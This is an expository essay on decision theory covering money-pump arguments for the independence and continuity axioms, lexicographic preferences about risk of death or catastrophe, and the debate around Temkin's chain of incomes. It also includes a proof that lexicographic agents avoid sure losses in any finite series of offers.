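At the second offer, the agent would take the $1 million, since it prefers A to B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to ApC. Paying leads to BpC minus $100, which the agent prefers to ApC if $100 is a small enough price, so it pays. However the die and the coin land, it is $100 worse off than if it had refused both offers and had BpC for free. The agent pays only once, before the die is rolled, to stop itself from making an exchange it would want to make afterwards.

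The axiom also forbids indifference between ApC and BpC when A is better than B. Gustafsson reduces this case to the previous one by subtracting a little money from A. If the amount is small enough, the result, A⁻, is still better than B. But A⁻pC is worse than ApC, so it is also worse than BpC. The same pump then works with A⁻ in place of A.

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences don't settle which of A and B such a person prefers in the pump above, so they need a pump of their own. Gustafsson builds one by modifying an argument that Howard Raiffa published in the 1960s:

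1. A coin decides which lottery the person will hold. Heads gives the 11% chance of $1 million, and tails gives the lottery with three possible prizes.
2. After the toss, the person can pay $2 to switch to the lottery they prefer, which is the 10% chance of $5 million after heads and the sure $1 million after tails. They will pay in either case.
3. Before the toss, the person can pay $1 to receive no further offers.

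Before the toss, the overall chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing, with or without the two switches, so the switches only cost the person $2. A person who foresees this will pay $1 to avoid that loss, although refusing every offer would have cost nothing.

Foresight does not protect an agent from these later pumps, because the agent pays as a result of what it foresees. The other main objection is that the agent could make a plan and stick to it, which McClennen called resolute choice. An agent who decides at the start to refuse both offers, and does so, keeps BpC for free. But if the die lands on 1 to 4, this agent has to keep the coin toss while preferring the $1 million. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to choose against a preference that already reflects everything one cares about. If making the plan changes the preference, the agent has escaped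 by giving up the preferences being criticised. A defender can also say, as Mark Machina did, that an outcome may be worth more or less depending on what else could have happened. Gustafsson thinks that a rational agent would not care about abandoned plans or lost opportunities for their own sake. He acknowledges that this claim about what is worth caring about goes beyond a purely formal theory of decision, and someone who rejects it can keep violating independence without paying.

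The money-pump argument for completeness is disputed because an agent with no preference between two options is permitted, but not required, to make the choices that lead to a loss. The argument works only if rationality requires the agent to guard against later choices that are merely permitted.

### Finite conflicts and infinite patterns

The money pumps for transitivity and independence both start from a few conflicting preferences. A cycle has three, A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. The violation of independence has two, A ≻ B and BpC ≻ ApC, for a particular p. The exploiter arranges a few offers so that these preferences apply at different points in the decision tree, and the agent pays now to avoid the result of what it would choose later.

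The reason lies in the form of the axioms. Transitivity and independence are claims about all lotteries, and independence is also a claim about every probability p, so a single counterexample involving a handful of lotteries refutes either one. Continuity says only that some probabilities p and q with a certain property exist, so to violate it an agent must have the wrong preference at every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

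Suppose an exploiter offers the candy lover three gambles on a second candy bar, with risks of death of one in ten, one in a thousand and one in a million. The candy lover refuses all three. So would an expected utility maximiser who assigns 2 to two bars, 1 to one bar and −1,000,000 to death. Even the safest gamble has an expected utility of

2 − 1,000,002/1,000,000 = 0.999998,

which is just below the 1 that the agent gets from keeping one bar. If the exploiter adds a gamble with a one-in-a-billion risk, an expected utility maximiser who assigns −1,000,000,000 to death would refuse that one too. For any finite list of risks, some finite utility for death produces the same refusals.

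The same is true of the lexi-optimist. Over any finite list of chances, a patient who accepts any chance of a cure makes the same choices as a patient for whom the cure has a very large finite value. So no finite selection of these preferences conflicts with the axioms of expected utility theory. Only the whole infinite pattern violates continuity, and a finite series of trades never covers all of it. This is an early sign that violating continuity alone does not expose an agent to a sure loss, which later proofs established.

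### Hammond's argument from consistent behaviour

In 1988, Hammond published a derivation of independence that doesn't need an exploiter. He considered rules that tell an agent which options are acceptable at every choice point of every decision tree. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a plain-language summary of the paper, which a language model wrote and Hammond approved. Three of its premises are enough for independence:

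- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever the shape of the trees.
- Consistency: the options that are acceptable at a choice point are the same as if the rest of the tree were a separate decision problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite decision tree with consequences of the relevant kind.

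To see how independence follows, suppose that an agent prefers A to B. In one tree, a die is rolled first, and the agent chooses between A and B only if it lands on 1 to 4. Otherwise the agent gets C. Consistency requires the agent to choose A over B, as it would if this were the whole problem, so its behaviour leads to ApC. In a second tree, the agent chooses between ApC and BpC before the roll. The same two lotteries are achievable in both trees, so consequentialism requires the agent to choose ApC in the second tree as well. So A ≻ B implies ApC ≻ BpC, which is the independence axiom.

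Completeness follows more easily in Hammond's result, because his rule must name at least one acceptable option at every choice point and so always produces a complete ranking. But when the rule accepts both of two options, the agent may find them equally good or may be unable to compare them. The result doesn't distinguish these cases, as Grilo concedes in reply to a comment.

The three premises do not imply continuity. They are equivalent to maximising a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence (plus a condition on events without given probabilities), so the candy lover can satisfy them in every tree. Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* later allowed infinitesimal probabilities in decision trees. Again, his axioms about behaviour implied an ordering that satisfies independence, but continuity had to be assumed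 separately.

To get expected utility, Hammond added the premise that behaviour varies continuously with the probabilities in the decision tree. The premise appears in his 1988 paper, and his 1998 handbook chapter, "Objective Expected Utility", uses it to argue for the continuity axiom. Gustafsson says his own money pumps for continuity have a similar structure.

Grilo summarises the premise as the claim that a small change in the odds can't abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable. Taken literally, this is too strong, because expected utility maximisers violate it. A maximiser who is indifferent between a sure candy bar and a gamble at p = 0.9999 finds both options acceptable, but finds the gamble unacceptable at any lower p. For expected utility maximisers to satisfy the premise, it has to be about limits. If an option is acceptable at every probability in a sequence that approaches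 p, it must also be acceptable at p.

The candy lover violates this version at p = 1, where the gamble becomes two bars for certain and one bar is no longer acceptable. One might object that p = 1 is a special case, because the branch that leads to death then has probability zero. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) allows only strictly positive probabilities in the lotteries in its trees.

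But the same jump occurs at ordinary probabilities. Suppose the candy lover must choose between two lotteries. The first gives one bar with probability ½, the second gives two bars with probability q, and both otherwise result in death. For every q below ½, the first lottery is safer, so it is the only acceptable choice. At q = ½, the risks are equal and only the second is acceptable.

The requirement of continuous behaviour mostly restates the continuity axiom rather than supporting it. In a tree with a single choice between B and ApC, the acceptable options simply reveal the agent's preference between the two. For these trees, continuous behaviour is Herstein and Milnor's mixture continuity, applied to choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. Someone who rejects the axiom because no chance of candy is worth any risk of death has the same reason to reject the requirement.

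One could try to defend continuous behaviour separately, on the grounds that we know probabilities only roughly. If an agent's choices jump at some probability, a tiny error about that probability can make it choose the wrong option. This is also true of expected utility maximisers near the point where they are indifferent, but they lose very little by choosing wrongly, because the two options are almost equally good. If the candy lover mistakes a one-in-a-billion risk of death for no risk, they lose a one-in-a-billion chance of survival. Whether that loss is small compared with a candy bar is the question that continuity is supposed to settle.

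Consistency has a kind of support that continuity lacks. An agent who prefers A to B and BpC to ApC wants one thing before the die is rolled and another afterwards, and it loses money to the pump because of that change. The candy lover never has this problem in trees with known probabilities, because a plan that is best by the candy lover's standards at the start is still best at every later point the plan leads to.

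## 2001 to 2022: the agent who refuses every small risk of catastrophe

The candy lover's plans never conflict with one another, but following them can mean giving up a great deal. A lexi-pessimist always takes the option with the smallest risk of the worst outcome, however much worse that option is in other ways.

### Safety at any price

Suppose a patient needs an operation and can choose between two hospitals. At the first, the risk of dying is 1 in 1,000, and everyone who survives is in pain for life. At the second, the risk is higher by 1 in a billion, and everyone who survives recovers completely. The patient cares first about survival and uses everything else only to break ties. Let death be (−1, 0), a life in pain (0, 1) and a full recovery (0, 1,000,000).

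| Hospital | Risk of death | Expected vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.001 | (−0.001, 0.999) |
| Second | 0.001000001 | (−0.001000001, 998,999.999) |

The patient chooses the first hospital, and would still choose it if a full recovery were worth a trillion. If a billion patients made the same choice, we would expect one fewer death, but about 999 million people who could have recovered would live in pain.

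Such cases arise even if the first tier allows only two values, say 1 for life and 0 for death, as *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2005) points out. No outcome is then just slightly worse than another on that tier, but a lottery can be, because its expected value there can be anything between 0 and 1.

The same pattern can arise in choices for a whole society. Stefánsson finds it in maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule that we should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction with no intelligent successors. Let B be a wonderful future, and let A be the same future with one extra minute of happy life for one person. Someone following maxipok would choose B over every gamble between A and extinction.

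### Do the lower tiers ever matter?

A lexi-pessimist consults the second tier only when the risks are exactly equal. But almost any choice slightly changes the chance of dying. For example, making coffee instead of tea changes how long someone stands next to a kettle. The two risks would almost certainly differ if we calculated them to enough decimal places.

One argument in online discussions of lexicographic preferences is that such an agent might as well drop its lower tiers, because they almost never affect its choices and thinking about them takes time and effort that the agent could use for its first aim.

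The argument is right about agents who never face a tie. Dropping the lower tiers would change none of their choices, so their violation of continuity doesn't affect what they choose. It would also turn them into ordinary expected utility maximisers who assign 1 to survival and 0 to death. A candy lover who dropped them would be indifferent between one bar and two, and would no longer violate continuity. Likewise, maxipok violates continuity only when combined with a preference for the extra minute of happy life if the risks are equal.

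But whether there is a tie depends on the agent's own probabilities. Suppose two hospitals differ only in their food. A patient with no evidence that either menu is safer may assign exactly the same risk of death to both. More research would probably break the tie, but until then the patient can choose by the second tier. A patient who had dropped the second tier would have no reason to choose the better food.

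The point about time and effort doesn't change this. If comparing the menus takes time the patient could use to reduce the risk of death, comparing them is the riskier option, and the first tier already rules it out. So the patient gains nothing more by ceasing to care about food.

Lower tiers also let people prefer coffee to tea without having to accept some risk of death for it, as continuity would require.

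### Certainty and safety

Marginal Revolution's short blog post *The Archimedean axiom* explains the axiom as "no lexicographic preferences for certainty". An agent with such preferences could also be a certainty-seeker, who is quite different from the lexi-pessimist. A certainty-seeker refuses any risk of death when a safe option is available, but trades off risks and benefits normally when some risk is unavoidable.

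Suppose a certainty-seeker chooses among risky options by expected utility, assigning 2 to two candy bars, 1 to one bar and −1,000,000 to death. Let G be a gamble that gives two bars but carries a one-in-a-billion risk of death. Like the candy lover, the certainty-seeker prefers one bar for sure to G.

Now suppose that a coin toss comes first. Tails means death, whatever the agent chooses, and heads gives the agent either one bar or G. Choosing G raises the overall risk of death from 0.5 to 0.5000000005. The certainty-seeker compares expected utilities and finds that G is better by

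½ × [2 − (1,000,002/1,000,000,000) − 1] ≈ 0.4995.

| Choice between one bar and G | Lexi-pessimist | Certainty-seeker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With no other risk | One bar | One bar |
| After heads, with death after tails | One bar | G |

The certainty-seeker prefers one bar to G, but prefers a fair coin toss between G and death to a fair coin toss between one bar and death. This violates independence, so the agent is open to the money pump for independence and will pay before the toss to avoid a later offer to exchange G for the bar. The lexi-pessimist prefers the bar in both cases, so this pump does not work against it.

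To tell which kind of agent a person is, we therefore need to know both whether they refuse to risk death for candy and what they choose when no option is safe. Someone who would refuse G but choose the second hospital is a certainty-seeker, or has ordinary preferences that assign a very large loss to death.

### The risks people already take

A familiar reply to the candy lover is that people risk death for trivial gains all the time. In Stefánsson's example, someone drops a £5 note and goes back across the street for it, although a car might kill them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's examples are crossing a busy street to reach a bargain and driving without a seat belt.

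But continuity is a claim about what rationality requires, so even if everyone takes such risks, it may still be rational to refuse them. People who take them may also not be thinking about death. And it is hard to find a case where the gain could not itself help the person survive. Someone who wants above all to stay alive might cross the street for £5 to spend on a smoke alarm.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz credit Magnus Jiborn with a harder version of the reply, which adds up the gains the agent forgoes. Suppose each errand is worth £5 and carries a one-in-a-billion risk of death. A million errands would bring in £5 million at a total risk of just under 1 in 1,000. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that a single decision can be reasonable even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy.

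This answer is for people who would accept all million errands as a package but refuse each errand on its own, a position that is harder to defend than lexi-pessimism. A lexi-pessimist doesn't need the answer, because they would refuse the package too.

Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, added a catastrophic outcome to a lottery and found that fear led some subjects to focus excessively on it. They report that functions based on expected utility did not fit the differences between subjects. But refusals of such lotteries could not by themselves establish a violation of continuity, because any finite list of refusals can be explained by assigning the catastrophe a large enough finite loss.

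### Chichilnisky's axioms for catastrophes

The experiment tested a theory that Graciela Chichilnisky had developed for global environmental risks. In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000), she argued that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are unsuitable for improbable events with major, irreversible consequences. In *The topology of fear* (2009), she traced the problem to a form of continuity that the economist Kenneth Arrow called monotone continuity.

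In this theory, an option assigns a utility to each possible state of the world. Monotone continuity concerns two options, f and g, with f preferred to g, and a sequence of ever smaller events with no state common to them all. It implies that, far enough along the sequence, changing what happens in those events cannot reverse the preference for f.

Chichilnisky replaces this requirement with three axioms:

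- The ranking of options is linear and continuous in their utilities.
- The ranking is sensitive to rare events.
- The ranking is sensitive to frequent events.

A ranking is insensitive to rare events if, for any f and g, there is some positive probability ε such that changes to f and g on events less probable than ε never affect which is better. She proves that monotone continuity is equivalent to this insensitivity.

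Expected utility theory is insensitive in this sense if utilities are bounded. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the expected utility of f exceeds that of g by 0.01. Changing both options on an event with a probability below 0.005 moves each expected utility by less than 0.005, so it cannot reverse their order. But the probability threshold ε depends on f and g, so an expected utility maximiser does not ignore every event below some fixed probability.

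Rankings that satisfy Chichilnisky's axioms combine expected utility with a second part that can give weight to events however improbable they are. Suppose the states are asteroid impacts of increasing severity. A ranking might give 90% of the weight to expected utility and 10% to the utility that an option approaches as impacts become more severe. Suppose option f has utility 1 in every state and option g has utility 0.95, so f is better. If f is changed to have utility 0 for all impacts above some threshold, the second part of its value becomes 0, however high the threshold and however improbable the impacts above it. Its total value is then at most 0.9, so g is better.

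This agent reacts strongly to extreme events but is not a lexi-pessimist. If g had utility 0.85 in every state, the agent would still choose the changed f when the threshold was high enough. The agent gives extreme losses finite weight, so a large enough benefit elsewhere outweighs them.

These rankings satisfy the continuity axiom for lotteries between options. Each option's value is a real number and, because the ranking is linear, a lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of its options' values, as in expected utility theory. Chichilnisky counts Herstein and Milnor's condition among the relatives of monotone continuity, but her rankings satisfy it for these lotteries. So her theory drops monotone continuity without dropping the axiom that the candy lover violates.

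Her case for the theory also rests partly on how people respond to fear, including evidence from brain imaging. This evidence may help predict what people choose, but showing that their choices are rational requires a further argument.

### Temkin's chain of incomes

In 2001, Larry Temkin raised a problem for people who reject continuity only when the possible loss is huge. He imagined a series of annual incomes that starts above $1 million and falls one dollar at a time to zero. The debate that followed was about which options are better, not about what any particular person prefers, so below ≻ means "better than" and ~ means "equally good".

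Temkin considered four principles:

- Continuity for easy cases: if B is slightly worse than A, and C is slightly worse than B, then B ~ ApC for some p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Transitivity.
- Substitution of equivalents: replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good prize or lottery leaves the value of the whole lottery unchanged.
- Discontinuity in the extreme case: no chance of a small improvement, however large, makes up for any risk of a huge loss.

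The first principle implies that some gamble between $500,001 and $499,999 is as good as $500,000 for certain. The last implies that no gamble between $1,000,001 and nothing is as good as $1,000,000 for certain. Temkin found both very plausible, but argued that the four principles are inconsistent. He also thought substitution was hard to deny, which gave readers the impression that transitivity was the principle to give up.

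Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a fatal flaw in his proof. Temkin assumed that each income has a real-valued utility V, and that the utility of a lottery is its expected utility. But for any three incomes A ≻ B ≻ C, this already gives

p = (V(B) − V(C)) / (V(A) − V(C)),

which is strictly between 0 and 1 and makes ApC exactly as good as B. The chain of small steps does no work. Temkin had assumed expected utility theory, which includes continuity, in order to prove continuity.

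### From small losses to disaster

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz gave a better proof, which doesn't assume any utilities. Take five outcomes, a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e, where each is slightly worse than the one before it and e is a disaster. (A realistic chain would be much longer.) Continuity for easy cases provides a balancing probability for each of the middle three. Suppose it is always 0.9:

- b ~ a0.9c
- c ~ b0.9d
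- d ~ c0.9e

By substitution, we can replace d in the second line with the lottery in the third, which gives c ~ b0.9(c0.9e). We can then replace c in the first line with this new lottery:

b ~ a0.9(b0.9(c0.9e)).

Transitivity connects the steps. Multiplying the probabilities gives a single lottery that is exactly as good as b for certain:

| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| a | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
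| c | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| e | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |

At best, this lottery replaces b with a, which is only slightly better, and it carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster. If the balancing probabilities are p, p′ and p″, the risk is (1 − p)(1 − p′)(1 − p″), which is positive because each probability is below 1. The risk is also positive for a chain of any other finite length.

The risk can be extremely small. If we start Temkin's chain at $1,000,001, the proof uses continuity for easy cases a million times. If even odds balance each one-dollar gain and loss, the resulting lottery has a risk of ruin of 1 in 2^1,000,000, or about 1 in 10^301,030. Michael Resnik's textbook *Choices* (1987) suggests that it may well be reasonable to take a risk as small as 1 in 10^1000 for a small gain. A lexi-pessimist refuses both risks. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree with Resnik that taking such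 a risk may be reasonable, but they ask whether refusing it has to be unreasonable.

Their result does not quite establish continuity for the extreme case, because the lottery can also yield b or c. Jensen proved a stronger result in *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom* (2012). In the five-outcome example, we can use independence to remove the intermediate outcomes.

We know that c is exactly as good as a lottery that gives b with probability 0.9, c with probability 0.09 and e with probability 0.01. Set aside the chance of c in this lottery. If what remains were better than c, independence would make the whole lottery better than c, and if it were worse, the whole lottery would be worse. So what remains must be exactly as good as c. It gives b with probability 90/91 and e with probability 1/91. Substituting this for c in b ~ a0.9c, and then removing b from the lottery in the same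 way, gives

b ~ a(819/820)e.

A 1 in 820 risk of disaster thus exactly balances the small improvement from b to a. This is continuity for the extreme case.

Jensen doubted that the stronger result was a problem for anyone. It uses only the order of the outcomes, while Temkin's principles are about the sizes of gains and losses. In the example, the proof would still work if c were much worse than b. Jensen argued that Temkin relied on two incompatible views of how value adds up, and that under each view, one of the principles loses its appeal. What remains is a corollary of expected utility theory.

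Whether a loss in Temkin's incomes counts as small depends on how we measure it. In dollars, every step is equally small, but a chance of gaining a dollar may not always make up for a risk of losing one, because the last dollar before zero might be special. If we instead measure a step by the odds needed to make up for it, the step is small only if some odds do make up for it. In the example, every step passes this test, and independence makes the total loss from b to e exactly 819 times the gain from b to a. That loss is large but finite, so a good enough chance of the gain outweighs the risk of it.

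### Which principle should go?

A lexicographic agent gives up continuity for easy cases. One such agent first minimises the chance of having no income, and uses expected income only to break ties. Their preferences satisfy transitivity and substitution, and they accept suitable gambles between neighbouring incomes as low as $1. But they prefer a certain $1 a year to any gamble between $2 and nothing, so losing the last dollar is infinitely worse for them than losing any other.

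Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubted that every such chain has to contain an infinite drop. Income affects many parts of life, such as food, housing and travel, but none of these seems to take absolute priority over the rest. So they looked at the other principles. They set aside rejecting transitivity, which they saw as a desperate measure, and considered substitution in more detail.

People who put extra value on safety, like those in Allais's example, violate substitution. In Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's version, someone is indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 90% chance of $3,000, but prefers a 45% chance of $3,000 to a 50% chance of $1,000.

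The philosopher G. E. Moore's view that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts might seem to support refusing every small risk of catastrophe. One objection is that the parts of a whole usually exist together and affect one another, while a lottery gives only one of its prizes. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the possibilities of winning the different prizes do exist together, so their combination could still matter.

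Even so, rejecting substitution does not solve the problem. The example with $3,000 depends on a large difference between winning and losing, and they give another version of their proof that only ever replaces an outcome with a lottery between its two neighbours. They also give a proof that doesn't use substitution. It extends continuity for easy cases to lotteries, and assumes that if x is slightly worse than y, then anything exactly as good as x is also slightly worse than y. In the five-outcome chain, the proof works as follows:

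1. Some lottery L between c and e is exactly as good as d. Since d is slightly worse than c, so is L.
2. Some lottery M between b and L is exactly as good as c. Since c is slightly worse than b, so is M.
3. Some lottery between a and M is exactly as good as b. M can lead to L, and L can lead to e, so this lottery carries a risk of disaster.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz conclude, without appealing to tiers, that continuity for easy cases is probably the principle to reject. At some point, the chain passes from satisfactory lives to unsatisfactory ones. Suppose this happens just below $20,000 a year. Someone with $20,000 for certain could reasonably refuse every gamble between $20,001 and $19,999, because they care about having at least a satisfactory life. The difference in dollars is tiny, but the gamble risks the satisfactory life they already have.

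In practice, no particular dollar separates a satisfactory income from an unsatisfactory one. This explains why continuity for easy cases looks so plausible, since we can never point to three neighbouring incomes and say that the principle definitely fails there. The sorites paradox has the same form. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, but if it never does, a single grain is a heap. If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, Temkin's small steps give us no more reason to accept a risk of disaster than the paradox gives us to believe that a single grain is a heap.

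But an agent who has to choose must set a threshold somewhere, and for a lexicographic agent its exact position matters a great deal. Someone who first maximises the chance of having at least $20,000 would refuse a gamble between a billion dollars a year and $19,999, however good the odds. If they had set the threshold one dollar lower, they would accept it.

### Trade-offs without independence

Stefánsson, whose paper appeared online in 2021, rejects independence for other reasons, so he didn't want to rely on substitution. He assumes continuity for each set of three neighbouring outcomes, the transitivity of indifference, and a principle he calls downward trade-off. This principle says that if you replace the worse outcome in any lottery between a better and a worse outcome with the next outcome down, some other probability of the better outcome, still below 1, makes up for the change.

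The argument starts from the second-best outcome, which is exactly as good as some lottery between its neighbours. Downward trade-off then lets us make the bad result one step worse, adjust the probability, and repeat until we reach the worst outcome. In the five-outcome chain, an expected utility maximiser would regard each of these lotteries as exactly as good as b:

| Possible results | Risk of the worse result |
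| --- | --- |
| a or c | 1 in 10 |
| a or d | 1 in 91 |
| a or e | 1 in 820 |

Because indifference is transitive, the agent is indifferent between b and the last lottery, which contains the risk of disaster. Stefánsson also considers a similar principle for improvements to the better outcome. Using both principles, he derives continuity for any three outcomes, however far apart they are.

He thinks the downward trade-off is hard to deny for someone who wants as much as possible of some continuous quantity, such as lifetime income, because each step down is tiny and we can adjust the probabilities as finely as we like. Someone who first minimises the chance of no income does deny it, at the step from $1 to nothing. They prefer a 1% chance of $1,000,001 and a 99% chance of $1 to a 99.9999% chance of $1,000,001 with nothing otherwise. This is consistent, but strange for someone who otherwise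 just wants more money.

Stefánsson therefore explores a compromise. He classes some outcomes as catastrophic and restricts both downward trade-off and continuity for neighbouring outcomes so that neither condition leads into the catastrophic group. The argument then stops before it reaches a catastrophe. For catastrophic outcomes, he suggests a condition called distance continuity, under which a chance of improvement can make up for a risk of catastrophe if and only if the improvement is large enough.

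Stefánsson's example has ten outcomes, ranked from O₁, the only catastrophe, up to O₁₀. Risking catastrophe can be justified only by an improvement of at least seven places. Some gamble between O₁₀ and O₁ is then as good as O₃, but no gamble between O₉ and O₁ is as good as O₈. This ranking would fit people who refuse to risk their lives for £5 but would for £5 million. Stefánsson admits that some opponents of continuity would refuse a risk of catastrophe for any improvement at all, but he finds that too extreme.

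The compromise is consistent with his other principles, but it conflicts with independence. Suppose that each outcome from O₃ to O₉ is exactly as good as a fifty-fifty gamble between its neighbours, and that O₃ is also exactly as good as a lottery that gives O₁₀ with probability 0.999 and O₁ otherwise. Under independence, the first assumption means that O₂ to O₁₀ are equally spaced in value, so O₈ is exactly as good as a 5/7 chance of O₁₀ and a 2/7 chance of O₃, and O₉ is exactly as good as a 6/7 chance of O₁₀ and a 1/7 chance of O₃.

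We can now replace O₃ in both lotteries with the lottery that is as good as O₃. This makes O₈ as good as a lottery between O₁₀ and O₁ with a 2 in 7,000 risk of catastrophe, and O₉ as good as one with a 1 in 7,000 risk. A gamble that gives O₁ with probability 1/6,999 and O₉ otherwise has an overall risk of exactly 2 in 7,000, so it must be as good as O₈. But distance continuity implies that no such gamble is as good as O₈.

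Stefánsson doesn't accept independence, so this is no objection to him on his own terms. But an agent who satisfies his conditions can be exploited by the money pump for independence, just as the certainty-seeker can. A lexi-pessimist avoids that pump by refusing the £5 million as well.

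## From 2009: why lexicographic preferences cannot be exploited for a sure loss

Lexi-pessimists may give up a great deal for a little safety, but no finite series of offers can make them lose for certain. *Money pumping* (Armstrong, 2009), a blog post about which axioms protect an agent from which kinds of exploitation, gives part of the reason. It distinguishes two kinds of pump. A strong pump returns the agent to what it held at the start, minus the payments, before any lottery resolves, so the exploiter can repeat it at once. A weak pump leaves the agent with what it would have had without trading, minus the payments, but some lotteries resolve along the way, so the exploiter needs a new lottery for each round.

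Armstrong's two theorems assume completeness and continuity. The first is that an agent is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. The second is that a transitive agent is immune to weak pumps if and only if its preferences satisfy independence. Continuity had no pump of its own, and Armstrong called it "a technical assumption". A reader pointed out in the comments that he hadn't explained why violating it would make anyone vulnerable. Armstrong then added a note that his results didn't need continuity at all, provided that independence took a slightly different form:

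If ApC ≻ BpD, then A ≻ B or C ≻ D.

He was more cautious in the comments. He wrote that without continuity, an agent who violates independence is still open to a weak pump, but the converse might be false. The converse matters for the candy lover because, if it were true, an agent that satisfies independence would be safe from weak pumps even without continuous preferences.

The converse does hold if independence covers indifference as well as strict preference. Suppose neither A ≻ B nor C ≻ D holds, so B ≿ A and D ≿ C. Independence gives BpD ≿ ApD and ApD ≿ ApC, so BpD ≿ ApC by transitivity. ApC ≻ BpD is therefore impossible, and the proof doesn't use continuity.

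Suppose an agent swaps BpD for ApC because it prefers ApC. In at least one of the two possible events, the agent then holds something better than it would have without the swap. The same is true of any later swap it accepts, so the exploiter can't bring it back to where it would have been in every event. The agent doesn't need foresight for this and can consider each trade on its own.

An agent whose independence covers only strict preference can be exploited. The person described earlier first minimises the risk of death, is indifferent between tea and coffee when there is no risk, and prefers the higher chance of tea when the risks are equal and positive. Suppose this person holds a ticket for tea minus a cent, with some risk of death, and an exploiter will offer them coffee instead if they survive. They would accept, since they prefer coffee to tea minus a cent once the danger has passed.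 But beforehand they prefer even tea minus two cents to coffee at the same risk, so they pay a cent to cancel the offer. They could have kept that cent by refusing both the cancellation and the coffee. This person violates continuity, but the pump works because they violate independence for indifference. Hausner's theorem excludes such preferences too.

### An expected utility maximiser for every finite problem

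Armstrong's argument is about swaps. A second argument shows that in any finite scheme, a lexicographic agent chooses exactly as some ordinary expected utility maximiser would.

Suppose an exploiter announces a finite series of offers, separated by chance events whose probabilities the agent knows. A plan fixes the agent's answer to every offer that might come up. There are finitely many plans, and following one amounts to holding a lottery over final outcomes. After chance has settled some of the events, the agent may need to compare the remaining parts of the plans. This adds more lotteries, but the total is still finite.

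Take an agent with two tiers, and let (x, y) be the expected vector of a lottery on the list. Two numbers are needed:

- d is the smallest difference between the first entries of any two lotteries, leaving out pairs whose first entries are equal.
- D is the largest difference between the second entries of any two lotteries.

Choose a number M greater than D/d, and give each lottery the score

M · x + y.

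If two lotteries have the same first entry, the terms with M cancel and the second entries decide, as they do for the lexicographic agent. If one lottery has the higher first entry, it is ahead by at least d on that entry, which adds at least M · d to its lead. This is more than D, and the other lottery can't make up more than D on the second entry. So the scores rank every pair of lotteries on the list as the lexicographic agent does, including the pairs between which it is indifferent. (If all the first entries are equal, any positive M will do.)

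The score is also an expected utility. Since x and y are both probability-weighted averages over outcomes, M · x + y is the average of a single utility that equals M times an outcome's first entry plus its second. For an agent with more tiers, we can combine the last two into one score, use that as the new last tier, and repeat. The process ends because a finite series of offers involves finitely many outcomes, and n outcomes never require more than n − 1 tiers.

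We still have to show that an expected utility maximiser avoids a sure loss. It reasons by backward induction, taking the option with the highest expected utility at the last choice. The value of an earlier choice is the highest value among its options, and the value of a chance event is the average value of what may follow. Working back to the start, the agent follows a plan with the highest expected utility. Refusing every offer is one of the available plans, so the agent's plan has at least as much expected utility as refusing. A plan that leads to a sure loss has less, because it leaves the agent worse off than refusing however the chance events turn out. So the agent never follows such a plan. The lexicographic agent ranks the same lotteries in the same way, so it never does either.

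### How large the weight must be

Let two candy bars be (0, 2), one bar (0, 1) and death (−1, 0), as before. The combined utilities are then 2, 1 and −M. Suppose the candy lover can keep one bar or take one of several gambles on two bars, and that the safest gamble carries a risk of death of one in a million. Its expected utility is

2 − (M + 2)/1,000,000,

which is below 1 whenever M is above 999,998. The general recipe gives the same number. The first entries of the sure bar and the gamble differ by 0.000001, the second entries differ by 0.999998, and dividing the second difference by the first gives 999,998. Any larger M makes an expected utility maximiser refuse all the gambles, just as the candy lover does.

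| Smallest risk of death on offer | M must be above |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 998 |
| 1 in a million | 999,998 |
| 1 in a billion | 999,999,998 |

When every option is risky, the relevant quantity is the smallest difference between risks. The patient choosing between two hospitals faced risks of 0.001 and 0.001000001. Neither is especially small, but they differ by only one in a billion. The second entries differ by 998,999, so M has to be above 998,999,000,000,000. An expected utility maximiser who chooses the life in pain at the first hospital must therefore regard death as about a quadrillion times as bad as missing one candy-sized benefit.

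No single M works for every problem. For any M, the expected utility maximiser with that M will accept a 1/(M + 3) risk of death for a second bar, and the candy lover will refuse it.

This doesn't help the exploiter, who has to announce the offers before the agent chooses. Making the risks smaller only changes which M fits. The candy lover never has to know M, which is used only in the proof.

A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar point informally, writing that a continuous theory can usually approximate a discontinuous one so well that the two look the same "in virtually all circumstances". Within a single finite problem, a continuous theory can match the discontinuous one exactly.

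### What the proof assumes

The agent has to know the offers in advance and predict its own later choices. A lexicographic agent can easily meet the second requirement, because its plans never conflict with its later preferences.

The series of offers also has to be finite. An infinite series could include gambles with risks of death of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on, so no M would be large enough for all of them. But infinite series cause trouble for expected utility maximisers too. Gustafsson describes an exploiter who offers more and more money in an endless series of trades. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has gained, but if it accepts every trade, it must return all the money and pay something extra. Each trade looks attractive to anyone who prefers more money to less.

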